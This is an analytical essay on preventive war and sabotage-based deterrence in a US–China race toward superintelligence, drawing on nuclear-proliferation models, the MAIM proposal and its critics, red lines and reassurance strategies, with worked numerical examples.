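The government can also wait for more evidence. Suppose its estimate is 44%, and a third independent sign, as strong as the first two, might appear in the next few months. The estimate would rise to 68% if the sign appeared and fall to 18% if it didn't.

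Attacking now is worth 22 − 20 = 2. Waiting, and attacking only if the sign appears, is worth about 7. The government would sometimes miss a real threat, but it would attack a harmless rival in only 17% of cases instead of 56%.

This assumes that the rival can't finish in the meantime. If it finishes before the government acts, it can no longer be stopped. At an estimate of 44%, waiting is better if a rival that is close has less than about a 50% chance of finishing during the wait. At 68%, waiting for a fourth sign is worthwhile only if that chance is below 3%. The threshold is lower because a government that is already fairly sure would learn little from another sign and could lose a lot if the rival finished first.

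### Watching a nuclear programme

Bas and Coe model this kind of waiting in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016). One state is building nuclear weapons in a two-stage programme. In each period it has a chance ε of completing the first stage and, after that, a chance λ of completing the second and getting the bomb. The other state has a chance σ in each period of seeing which stage the programme has reached. It attacks if it sees that the programme is in the second stage and relaxes if it sees that the programme is still in the first.

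When no news arrives, its suspicion grows. After i periods of silence, the chance that the programme has reached the second stage is

S ÷ ((1 − ε)^i + S),

where S is the sum of ε(1 − ε)^(i−j)(1 − λ)^j for every j from 1 to i. Suppose a period is a year, ε is 20% and λ is 10%. The estimate is 18% after one silent year, 32% after two and 43% after three. A government with a threshold of 40% would attack after the third year without having learned anything new, and there would be a 57% chance that the programme was still in its first stage. Bas and Coe call this a *mistaken* preventive war.

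Suspicion doesn't always keep growing. If the second stage is easier than the first, a long silence suggests that the programme is stuck in the first stage, because a programme in the second stage would probably have produced a bomb by now. With ε at 10% and λ at 30%, the estimate never rises above 26%.

In the model, the attacker sets a limit on how long it will wait. Waiting another period postpones the damage of war and may bring reassuring news, but it also gives the programme another chance to succeed. The attacker waits less if the bomb would shift the balance of power more or if war would do less damage.

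Better monitoring makes mistaken wars less likely, but it generally makes war more likely overall. Suppose λ is 10% and the attacker never acts on suspicion alone, so none of its wars is mistaken. If the attacker has a 10% chance each year of seeing the programme's stage, the programme ends in war 47% of the time and produces a bomb the other 53%. If that chance rises to 50%, the programme ends in war 82% of the time and produces a bomb 18% of the time.

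Better monitoring can help the state building the bomb if the attacker is very impatient. Suppose the attacker strikes after one year without news, and ε is 20%. If the attacker's chance of seeing the programme's stage rises from 10% to 50%, the programme's chance of success rises from 2.2% to 3.3%, because the attacker more often sees that the programme is at an early stage and gives it another year.

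Measures that slow a programme down can also backfire. If the second stage becomes much harder, the attacker generally waits longer, and the extra time can more than make up for the slower work. A small delay does slow the programme, because it doesn't change when the attacker would strike.

### How well the nuclear record fits

Bas and Coe tested whether states tend to attack, or seriously consider attacking, a nuclear weapons programme they believe is nearing success. They used 22 episodes and treated a programme that had to start again as a new one, so Iraq's programme before Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981 is separate from the one that followed. A programme counted as "nearing success" if the low end of the estimated time to completion was four years or less.

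*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* concludes that a nuclear programme's progress, and intelligence estimates of that progress, explain how most of the confrontations it examines developed and ended. It says this contradicts earlier studies. Iran shows how estimates of progress can rise and fall. From 2003 to early 2005, the United States and Israel apparently thought Iran was within four years of a bomb. New developments in 2005 led the United States to postpone its estimated date to 2010 at the earliest.

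North Korea shows how a state monitoring a rival's weapons programme can miss its chance to attack preventively. By 2001, US intelligence believed that North Korea had already obtained nuclear weapons in the mid-1990s. On Bas and Coe's reading, American analysts therefore never judged the programme of 1995 to 2006 to be close to success, and their estimates moved straight from too early for an attack to too late.

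Three of the best-known attacks fit the theory less well. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Iraq repeatedly struck Iran's Bushehr reactor in the 1980s. Bas and Coe assume that no potential attacker thought any of these programmes was nearing success, since none had yet finished a suitable reactor. One explanation for the attacks is that q falls as p rises. A half-built reactor is an easy target, while a finished one may have produced material that the other side can hide. By the time a state has better evidence, a strike may therefore no longer work.

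The data are also limited. Bas and Coe had intelligence estimates only from the United States, so they often had to assume that other potential attackers had the same estimates. They coded the United States as having seriously considered attacking Libya in 2003, but only tentatively, because the relevant documents were still secret. They report that their results are qualitatively the same without their changes to the list of attacks. Even so, 22 episodes are too few to show precisely how much an estimate of four years, rather than six, raises the chance of an attack.

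### When the threat of attack deters a programme

In Bas and Coe's model, the state building a bomb always continues unless the two sides reach a deal. Debs and Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), instead let the target decide whether to start building. If it arms, the other state detects this with probability d. There are no false alarms, but when the other state detects nothing, the target may be either not arming or arming undetected.

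Suppose arming costs the target 0.1 and would gain it 0.4 at its rival's expense, while a preventive war would destroy 0.2 in total. The target gains from arming in secret only if

(1 − d) × 0.4 > 0.1,

so it won't arm if d is at least 75%. Below that level, neither side can afford to be predictable. If the watching state never attacked without evidence, the target would always arm. If it always attacked, the target would have no reason to arm and the war would be pointless. In equilibrium, the target therefore arms some of the time, and the watching state sometimes attacks after seeing nothing. The table applies Debs and Monteiro's formulas to these numbers.

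| Chance of detecting that the target is arming | Chance that the target arms | Chance of war | Share of wars that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | 72% | 42% |
| 50% | 67% | 67% | 25% |
| 70% | 77% | 62% | 6% |
| 75% or more | 0% | 0% | – |

Better detection steadily reduces both the chance of war and the share of wars that are mistaken, and war disappears once detection reaches 75%. Below that point, the improvement comes entirely from fewer attacks on innocent targets. The target arms more often as detection improves, because the watching state becomes less likely to attack without evidence.

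Debs and Monteiro use the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 as an example of a mistaken preventive war. The US government argued that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and hiding other banned weapons. International inspectors returned to Iraq before the war and found no evidence that the nuclear programme had resumed. After the invasion, an American-led team concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991. The model helps explain why the inspectors' failure to find evidence didn't reassure American leaders. Iraq had hidden weapons work before, so they could treat the lack of evidence as a sign of successful concealment.

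Some of the American evidence was wrong, which can't happen in the model. US officials said that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, when the tubes were for rockets. A state can therefore start a mistaken war because of false alarms as well as missing evidence. The American government also had other motives for invading, so a better estimate might not have prevented the war.

### Why a better signal need not make war less likely

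*Arms Races and War* (Balsgaard 2016), a doctoral thesis, shows in a chapter written with Thomas Jensen that improving information about an opponent does not necessarily make war less likely, even though perfect information would remove wars caused by uncertainty about that opponent.

In the model, state A demands a share of some resource, and state B either accepts or fights. Suppose each would win a war half the time and the winner takes everything. War costs A 0.2 of the resource. It costs B 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, and A thinks these are equally likely. B accepts any demand up to 0.5 plus its cost of war, so A can demand 0.6, which B always accepts, or risk war by demanding 0.7 or 0.8. Before choosing its demand, A receives a signal of B's cost, but the signal may be wrong.

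| Chance that A's signal is correct | Chance of war |
|---|---|
| 33% (pure guesswork) to 50% | 0% |
| 60% | 13% |
| 70% | 15% |
| 90% | 5% |
| 100% | 0% |

When the signal is poor, A doesn't trust it and makes the safe demand. Once the signal is correct 60% of the time, A trusts it enough to demand 0.7 when it indicates a medium or high cost. At 70%, A demands 0.8 when the signal indicates a high cost. A is misled less often as the signal improves, but it makes larger demands when it is misled. A weighs the signal correctly, so it isn't overconfident in the usual sense.

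An earlier model by Reed (2003) suggested that more precise information always makes war less likely. Balsgaard and Jensen explain that Reed compared situations where the average estimate stays the same and only its spread changes. New evidence in a single crisis usually moves the average too, and can move it towards a dangerous mistake.

Balsgaard and Jensen's model is about the cost of war, not a coming shift in power, but the decision rule can produce the same effect. A government with no evidence beyond the original 10% estimate would never attack. If it could look for two independent signs, each with the usual probabilities, it would see both in 145 of 1,000 cases and attack each time. In 81 of those 145 cases, the rival would not be close and the war would be unnecessary. By the government's own figures, the information would still make it better off on average.

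The effect of better monitoring therefore depends mainly on whether it changes what the target does. In Debs and Monteiro's model, good monitoring prevents war because a target that expects to get caught doesn't start arming, whereas in Bas and Coe's model the target continues anyway, and good monitoring lets the attacker see when to strike. AI development is probably closer to the second case unless the two sides have an agreement, because AI is worth building for commercial reasons even if it brings no military advantage. Those commercial benefits lower the net cost of arming, which makes the target harder to deter. In Debs and Monteiro's formula, if arming cost the target only 0.02 instead of 0.1, the chance of detection needed to deter it would rise from 75% to 95%.

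### Limits of the nuclear comparison

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post, applies Fearon's theory to AI. It argues that private information and especially the commitment problem create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. The commitment problem does seem to apply to AI, because a state with a decisive lead could hardly make a credible promise never to use it. The models of when states attack are harder to apply to AI.

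A nuclear programme has a recognisable end point, the bomb, so analysts who disagree about the date still agree on what they are predicting. An AI programme has no equivalent, so Bas and Coe's four-year cutoff would have no clear meaning for AI. Two analysts who agree about a rival's current models may still disagree about whether the rival is one year or ten from a decisive advantage.

The model also assumes that everyone knows immediately when a state gets nuclear weapons. Because AI developers can keep their systems private, a government could attack to stop an advance that had already happened, and the rival might use its new capability to retaliate.

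An attack on an AI programme may also achieve less. Bombs can destroy data centres, as Iran showed in March 2026 when it struck Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. But the rival could keep copies of its models and methods elsewhere, and its researchers would still know how to build more. One reason to doubt that states would start a preventive war is that they might not be able to eliminate a rival's programme, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), a review of the dangers of racing. Losing a large share of its chips would still set a rival back, so the value of an attack depends on how long the delay would last.

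The case for attacking depends heavily on how long that delay lasts. In a longer version of Debs and Monteiro's model, a preventive war stops the target from arming for a limited number of periods. Suppose that each side values the next period 10% less than the current one and that detection is poor. If an attack delays arming by only one period, war is possible only if the target's gain from arming in each later period would exceed about 58% of the war's cost. If the delay is ten periods, that threshold falls to 16%. Knowledge that is easy to copy shortens the delay and so weakens the case for attacking.

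Easy copying also reduces L, because a government that expected to catch up within months would have less to fear from its rival's success.

The two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons, unlike the targets of past preventive attacks. Suppose a strike on a rival's data centres carried a 3% risk of nuclear war, and such a war would be a loss of 1,000 on the scale used earlier. This would add 30 to C, and the attack would not be worthwhile even if the government were certain that its rival was close. But if the government thought a rival's decisive lead would be as bad as nuclear war, L would also be 1,000, and the threshold would be only 10%. A government can't use the rule to determine which of these values of L is right.

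Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless activity. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and think a government might take that risk again to avoid a decisive disadvantage, especially if the rival's AI was visibly improving itself very rapidly. The government would then also have little time to check the evidence.

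The size of L depends partly on whether AI could remove a rival's ability to retaliate. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani discuss the fear that advanced AI could find and destroy all of an adversary's nuclear weapons. Fearon argues in an essay for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that countermeasures could defeat such efforts, even by a superintelligence. If he is right, a state with a secure nuclear force could survive a rival's lead in AI and would have less reason to attack. But a government that doubted its nuclear force was secure might still attack out of fear.

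Rendall and colleagues warn that because AI capability is so hard to measure, two sides could go to war with each confident of winning, as Russia was against Japan in 1904. For example, if one side had secretly broken into the other's military networks, the victim would overestimate its own strength, and the intruder could not correct the mistake without losing its access.

Leaders may not believe in the threat at all. Rendall and colleagues expect many to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would lower the risk of preventive war but also leave governments unprepared for accidents. Burdette and Demelash set out the factors that would affect the risk in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to the newsletter Import AI, RAND's answer is that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. The newsletter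 describes a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, since explaining how powerful AI could become might also make an attack more tempting.

The p in the decision rule is the leaders' own estimate, which may differ from the one experts would give them. Leaders who have ignored the subject for years might raise their estimate from 5% to 60% in a week after one dramatic demonstration. They would then decide whether to attack with little experience of judging such evidence.

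A preventive motive could also make an existing dispute more dangerous without causing a war by itself. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would raise the chance of a crisis over Taiwan turning into war. A government that would never bomb a rival's data centres outside a crisis might be less willing to compromise during one if it expected the rival to grow stronger over time.

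Governments can also raise the threshold for attack by reducing the damage that a rival's lead would do. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, whoever reaches advanced AI first. If such measures cut L from 100 to 60 in the original example, p would have to be above 67% instead of 40% to justify an attack. An estimate of 44% would no longer be enough, whether or not the signs behind it were independent.

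### What simulation games can add

No state has yet had to decide whether to start a war over a rival's advanced AI, so some researchers use games instead. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) describes Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise in which teams act as governments and AI companies. The paper draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years.

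Races tended to destabilise the simulated world. Players often reached international agreements, but these were fragile. Unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of AI development. Cybersecurity also mattered a great deal, which fits the argument that a lead is less secure if rivals can steal it.

Facilitators noticed these patterns informally, not in a controlled experiment. The games' designers decided how fast AI advances and what it can do, so a game in which AI brings sudden, decisive power may produce conflict because of its rules. Players also know that nobody will die if they order an attack, and they have a few hours to make decisions that a real government might debate for months.

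Even a careful count of game outcomes would leave wide uncertainty. If none of 43 independent games had ended in a preventive attack, the true rate in such games could still be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence. Nobody knows how the rate among players relates to the rate among heads of government. Games are more useful for finding options and misunderstandings that planners have overlooked than for estimating how often leaders would attack.

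## Deterring a rival by threatening sabotage when its progress is hard to see

A government may be able to deter a rival from seeking a decisive lead in AI by threatening to attack its AI programme whenever it gets close to one. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a strategy based on this idea, which they named Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

### How the threat should work

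Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain, could dominate all others, and that a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was complete, and since every major power can foresee this, none should try to build superintelligence alone. This arrangement is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear states deter an attack by threatening to retaliate. Under MAIM, states instead threaten to attack before the danger arrives.

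David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) but expressing his own views, describes an escalation ladder that runs from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks and physical strikes to wider hostilities. Each step gives the rival a chance to back down. Hendrycks and his co-authors also want the two sides to discuss their limits, verify each other's conduct, and build data centres in remote places where an attack would kill fewer people.

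For the threat to work, the state making it has to notice a dangerous project in time and tell it apart from ordinary AI work. The rival has to believe that it will be sabotaged if it races and won't be if it holds back, because it would have no reason to hold back if it expected an attack either way.

A short calculation, which is not part of the original proposal, shows how both kinds of error weaken the threat. Suppose reaching superintelligence alone is worth G to a state, and sabotage destroys its project and costs it a further K. A racing state suffers sabotage with probability d, and a restrained state suffers it by mistake with probability f. Racing is the better choice if

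(1 − d) × G > (d − f) × K.

If G is 100, K is 50, d is 80% and f is 10%, the left side is 20 and the right side is 35, so the state holds back. If its rival catches only 60% of racing projects, the sides become 40 and 25, and the state races. It also races if its rival still catches 80% but attacks restrained projects half the time, because the right side then falls to 15 while the left stays at 20.

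### Four obstacles to observation

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that the United States and China are prone to both errors. The first of his four reasons is the choice of proxies. MAIM relies heavily on watching compute, chips and data centres, but a breakthrough could come from a new algorithm, a new model design or more efficient use of data. Arnold's example is DeepSeek-R1, which surprised senior American policymakers. He wants intelligence agencies to track all these things, along with talent and energy. Tracking more may not help much, though, because a new algorithm is far harder to see from abroad than a data centre.

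Progress may also be so fast that a developer makes a breakthrough and deploys it before its rivals understand what has happened. Suppose a state has a 20% chance each month of discovering a secret project. It would discover a year-long project 93% of the time, but a two-month project only 36% of the time. With the values of G, K and f used above, the threat of sabotage would deter the year-long project but not the two-month one.

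Arnold also worries that development is dispersed. He counts at least a dozen American companies working on frontier models, some of them at several sites. Their poor security makes them fairly easy for China to spy on. Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate, although many publish their models. The Chinese government would therefore see more of its rival's progress than the American government would. Monitoring is probably less difficult than the number of companies suggests, since only those with very large data centres could attempt the projects MAIM is mainly meant to deter.

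Finally, spying can itself cause a crisis. An agency that breaks into a laboratory to check its progress could also steal its methods, and a government that discovers the intrusion can't be sure which the agency intended. Fear of sabotage also gives each side a reason to spread false information understating its progress. Once the other side suspects this, it may disbelieve even a truthful report that a project has stopped.

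### From a mistaken estimate to an attack

In Arnold's example of a false positive, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service, and American analysts conclude that it is racing to superintelligence. The United States sabotages the project, China retaliates, and the two countries escalate over a threat that never existed. In his example of a false negative, American spies miss a powerful new model architecture, so the United States does nothing and China reaches superintelligence first.

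Mutual fear can lead to an attack even if neither side thinks the other is close to superintelligence. Suppose a state loses 20 if it strikes first, 50 if it waits and is struck, and nothing if it waits and is not struck. It will strike first if it sees more than a 40% chance of being struck. Suppose American leaders see a 30% chance that China will misread an ordinary American project and attack it, so they wait. Then they realise that Chinese leaders have the same worry about them and might attack for that reason too. If this raises their estimate to 45%, the United States strikes. In military terms this is a preemptive attack, although it grew out of a threat of preventive attack.

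The example assumes that a first strike prevents the other side's attack. Damaging a rival's data centres would not disable its hackers or its missiles, so the advantage of striking first may be small. The pressure to finish first is stronger. Michael Mazarr of RAND, the American think tank, points out that a state which reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could then block an attack. The threat of sabotage might therefore make a state hurry. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr also repeats a warning from an earlier essay with his colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

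Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that these dangers come from the race itself. They argue that states that can't see each other's progress clearly would be tempted to attack even if no one had proposed MAIM, and that talks, inspections and graduated responses should make mistakes less likely. They are right about the temptation, but a government that has promised to attack may feel obliged to do so on weak evidence, to keep its threats believable. So Arnold's objection still holds against a threat backed only by espionage. It is weaker if both sides accept inspections, though much of the stability would then come from the inspections.

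### How well the defence answers other objections

MAIM needs a *red line*, a limit that triggers sabotage when a rival crosses it. Hendrycks's main example is an *intelligence recursion*, in which many AI systems develop the next generation of AI without human involvement. Abecassis objects that waiting for a recursion means acting about as late as possible, and that the recursion might be over before a rival could identify it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, by most projections, getting from recursion to superintelligence would take months to years.

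Even a recursion that takes months might leave a rival little time. In Gan's scenario, the rival would have about three months to detect the work, check the evidence and choose a response. The objection is much weaker if the recursion takes years.

Abecassis also thinks the plan is circular. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but a state can't make a believable threat about conduct it can't observe without inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to start with espionage and develop into verification, which would solve the problem only if the early espionage were good enough to make the threat believable. Even with access to Anthropic's staff and data, METR could estimate the company's acceleration only within a wide range. Spies might steal documents that METR never saw, but they would find it hard to do better consistently,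 so the objection still holds.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that a state that stops its project to avoid sabotage loses the project anyway, so sabotage adds no further penalty. K in the calculation above is then zero, and racing is worthwhile unless sabotage is certain. Abecassis adds that sabotage would probably delay a project without ending it. In the role-playing exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, and both programmes slowed down but neither stopped. A state could raise K by threatening targets unrelated to AI, but this would increase the risk of war.

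Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that won't stop. The state would have to spend money protecting its data centres, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is weaker than claiming that MAIM prevents races. Protection is poor evidence of hostile intentions, because a state that only feared attack would protect its data centres too. Mazarr recommends that the United States protect its own for defensive reasons.

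A rival may also doubt that the attacks would come. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that in 2018 the US government declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. According to Mazarr, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that intelligence agencies and cyber forces already prepare such operations routinely, and that opinions about which attacks are legitimate can change. These points make the threat of limited sabotage believable, but they give less support to threats of the large attacks that a state might need to stop a determined rival.

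The reply is more successful against the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, including an unmistakable trigger and a known attacker, and find that MAIM lacks most of them. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, so it can work even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage. Fear of unexplained failures could discourage a project. But early sabotage is also meant as a warning, and a company that mistook it for a software fault would not know it had been warned.

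Delaney's later *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* estimates the probability of each step in the argument. He gives about a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The result is sensitive to these estimates, since raising all three by ten percentage points gives 39% and lowering them by ten gives 15%.

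### Agreeing where the line is

Two states can measure each other's AI progress perfectly and still end up in conflict. Suppose American leaders believe that China will attack only when AI does all of an American company's research, but Chinese leaders have decided to attack at 60%. A company that reaches 70% will provoke an attack, even though both governments know the true figure. To avoid this, the states need *common knowledge* of the threshold for attack. Each must know the threshold, know that the other knows it, and know that the other knows this too.

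Even when a limit is agreed, measurement error makes it hard to tell whether a developer has crossed it. Suppose the limit is 100 on some index and the watching state's estimates have a standard error of 10. A developer that stops at 90 will still appear to be over the limit 16% of the time. If the watching state acts only on estimates above 120, it will rarely attack a developer that has kept to the limit, but one at 110 will escape 84% of the time. A developer that learns about this margin may treat the real limit as well above 100.

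The two states therefore also need to agree on how much evidence justifies an attack. Suppose there are two independent signs of racing. A racing state shows each sign 80% of the time and a restrained state shows each 10% of the time. The table uses the earlier values of G and K.

| Sabotage if the rival shows | Racing state suffers sabotage | Restrained state suffers sabotage | Value of racing | Value of restraint |
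|---|---|---|---|---|
| One particular sign | 80% | 10% | −20 | −5 |
| Either sign | 96% | 19% | −44 | −9.5 |
| Both signs | 64% | 1% | 4 | −0.5 |

A government that waits for both signs will almost never attack a restrained rival, but in this example it will no longer deter a racing one. If it acts on either sign alone, it deters racing but attacks nearly one in five restrained rivals. Better evidence would ease this trade-off, which making the rule stricter or looser can't do.

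Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. No rival has tested how destructive a cyberattack on American infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response. Delaney gives the similar example of Russia, which doesn't know exactly which aerial incursions would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft but is still restrained by the uncertainty. In both cases the threatened state gives up little by staying well away from the line. The further back an AI developer stays, the more useful products and income it gives up, so it has more reason to find out how far it can go. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line as vague as "AGI" would not work, and expect continuing talks to clarify what each side would tolerate.

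### Red lines on compute, automated research and tested capability

A red line can limit a developer's resources, the way it does research, or what its models can do. Each invites different mistakes.

| Red line | Likely false positive | Likely false negative | When a breach could become visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Chips or data centres for ordinary services | More efficient methods; hidden or scattered chips | Early, sometimes during construction |
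| Automated research | Heavy use of AI that people still direct | Gradual automation inside a company | Late, once research may already be speeding up |
| Tested capability | High test scores that don't carry over to real use | Private models; abilities added after testing | After training, if the watching state can test the model |

A limit on compute is the easiest to monitor from outside, but it can become outdated. If an agreement banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations and better methods then made training four times as efficient, a permitted run of 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations would achieve what a run of 10²⁶ once did. The limit would have to fall over time, and the two sides would have to agree by how much. Abecassis favours early limits of this kind, on advanced chip production or the concentration of computing power, and accepts that they would delay some benefits of AI.

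Automated research is closest to what MAIM is meant to deter, but it arrives gradually. A company can hand AI a little more work each month without ever taking a step that looks like a breach. Wildeford and Delaney call this "salami slicing". Because companies count AI's share of research differently, a foreign government that stole accurate internal figures could still misread them.

A line based on tested capability, such as skill at cyberattacks, applies directly to what a model can do. But developers can cross it by accident because they can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at a particular task. Abecassis notes that further training and better supporting software can also add abilities after a model is tested. Progress in one field often brings progress in others, so a company that wants a better programming assistant may end up with a model that is better at AI research.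 Its intentions are therefore a poor guide to whether it will cross the line.

Researchers disagree about whether red lines are useful. One participant in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* said that the more concrete a line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger behind it. A former researcher at a leading company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". The same tradeoff applies when choosing between a red line based on compute and one based on automated research. A chip count leaves less room for dispute, but it is a weak indicator of how close anyone is to a recursion.

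A limit on computing power seems the least bad of these options for triggering a threat of force, because it gives the most time to correct a mistake. If a rival exceeded the limit, the threatening government could first demand an inspection, and inspectors could then examine the research and test the models. A government that sabotaged every large data centre without this step would often be attacking ordinary businesses. This approach still depends on the rival letting inspectors in, and it would miss a project that needed little computing power.

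### Lowering the rival's fear

A leading state could also try to convince its rivals that they don't need to attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States might show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, which the paper calls "trampling" it. The paper starts from the premise that a rival acts on the threat it perceives, so fear could lead to war even if a decisive advantage is technically impossible.

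Reassurance is difficult because an aggressive state would offer it too. Suppose the United States spent a large sum on a gesture of goodwill. A peaceful government might pay that much to avoid a war, but a government that planned to dominate its rivals would pay at least as much, because it needs time to finish its AI and so would gain even more from avoiding one. Rivals therefore couldn't tell from the gesture which kind of government had made it.

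A promise is more convincing if breaking it is expensive. Patell and Guest suggest that a state could place assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its promise. If dominating a rival were worth 100 to an aggressive government, a deposit of 60 would not deter it, but one of 120 would. However, the gains from dominance might be so large that no practical deposit could match them, which Patell and Guest call the *power shift problem*. They also describe a *type shift problem*, in which a government with peaceful intentions today may change its mind or lose office before it has the power to dominate anyone.

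The strongest reassurance would make trampling impossible, for instance through AI systems that refuse to help with it. Nobody can yet build models that reliably refuse, and a rival would also need proof that no other powerful system existed in secret. The same difficulty of observation weakens MAIM, but reassurance is somewhat easier to achieve because it can succeed without proof.

Suppose a rival will attack if it sees more than a 12% chance of being trampled. It thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 60% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it to trample others. Multiplied together, these give a 15% chance of being trampled, so the rival attacks. If diplomacy and institutional safeguards cut the chance that the United States would use its advantage this way to 35%, the overall risk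 falls to 10.5% and the rival doesn't attack. If the rival were certain that AI would give the United States a decisive advantage, the same measures would lower the risk only from 50% to 35%, and it would still attack. Patell and Guest therefore consider restraint hard to demonstrate once American dominance is certain, and more feasible to demonstrate while rivals are unsure.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that states can't trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest object that this overlooks the possibility of deliberately building trust. The disagreement is partly about timing, because reassurance is most likely to work early, when it only needs to change a rival's estimate slightly, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja are mainly concerned with a rival that is already close.

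### Why racing may invite attack

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons to expect an attack. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. There is less reason to race if these assumptions are wrong, but if they are right, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival and might risk a limited attack to stop it.

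Katzke and Futerman think the United States could race without a serious risk of war in only three situations. The first is that its rivals do not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing for it either. The second is that the project stays secret, which would be hard given its size. The third is that China expects to win and so sees no need to attack, but then the race would be too close to leave the United States time for safety work. A fourth possibility is that China understands the danger but considers an attack too risky or unlikely to succeed. Katzke and Futerman accept that fear of nuclear retaliation could hold a rival back, but think it might still risk an attack in the hope of keeping the war limited.

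If rivals can steal the project's work, the United States may lose its lead, but if they can't, they have more reason to attack. That reason is weaker if they can see the project's progress without stealing its work, since they could then wait until the danger was clearer.

Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table, read in the usual order, swaps the last two payoffs, which would contradict their description.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will do the same.

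The states need so little trust only because racing alone is worth so little. If it were worth 9 instead of 2, each state would need to be at least 50% confident that the other would hold back. If it were worth more than 10, each would race regardless of what it expected its rival to do. Katzke and Futerman defend the low value by pointing to the risks of war, loss of control of the AI, and the concentration of power in whoever controls it. A government that thought it could manage these dangers would value racing alone more highly and need much better evidence that its rival would hold back.

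They are also more optimistic than Abecassis about getting that evidence, because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, which would make an agreement verifiable. Abecassis expects dangerous abilities to emerge from general progress. Recent experience favours Abecassis, since companies use the same models to write software for customers and to speed up their own research. The evidence they cite that the losing side attacks is also limited. It includes the war game Intelligence Rising, in which the losing side often attacked, but the game's designers decided how powerful AI would become.

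### Proposals and official positions in 2026

According to Mazarr, neither the American nor the Chinese government seemed to be thinking in terms of MAIM by early 2026. American officials assumed the United States was ahead and could stay there. Most reports on Chinese official views suggested that experts there saw a gradual competition, in which applying AI widely mattered as much as having the best model. The two governments therefore lack the shared understanding that a threat of sabotage needs to deter, though this also lowers the immediate danger.

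Mazarr proposes an alternative he calls *Resilient Equilibrium*. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also keep up in AI development, gather better intelligence about foreign progress, and protect its infrastructure well enough to withstand attacks. Frelinger and Mueller's rideout strategy also relies on resilience. Mueller co-wrote the earlier RAND critique of MAIM.

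The case for this approach depends on Mazarr's forecast that superintelligence will develop gradually and unevenly, so that no single advance gives one country complete dominance. If AI research suddenly accelerated, a country might break its promise not to attack at the first serious scare. METR found that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed, which shows that progress can accelerate within a year, but not that one developer can leave all the others behind.

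Mazarr's plan also makes observation harder. He wants the United States to know as much as possible about Chinese AI while hiding and dispersing parts of its own. If China did the same, each side would be better protected but would see less of the other. The plan's formal promises and public assurances would then have to reassure governments no longer able to count each other's data centres with much confidence.
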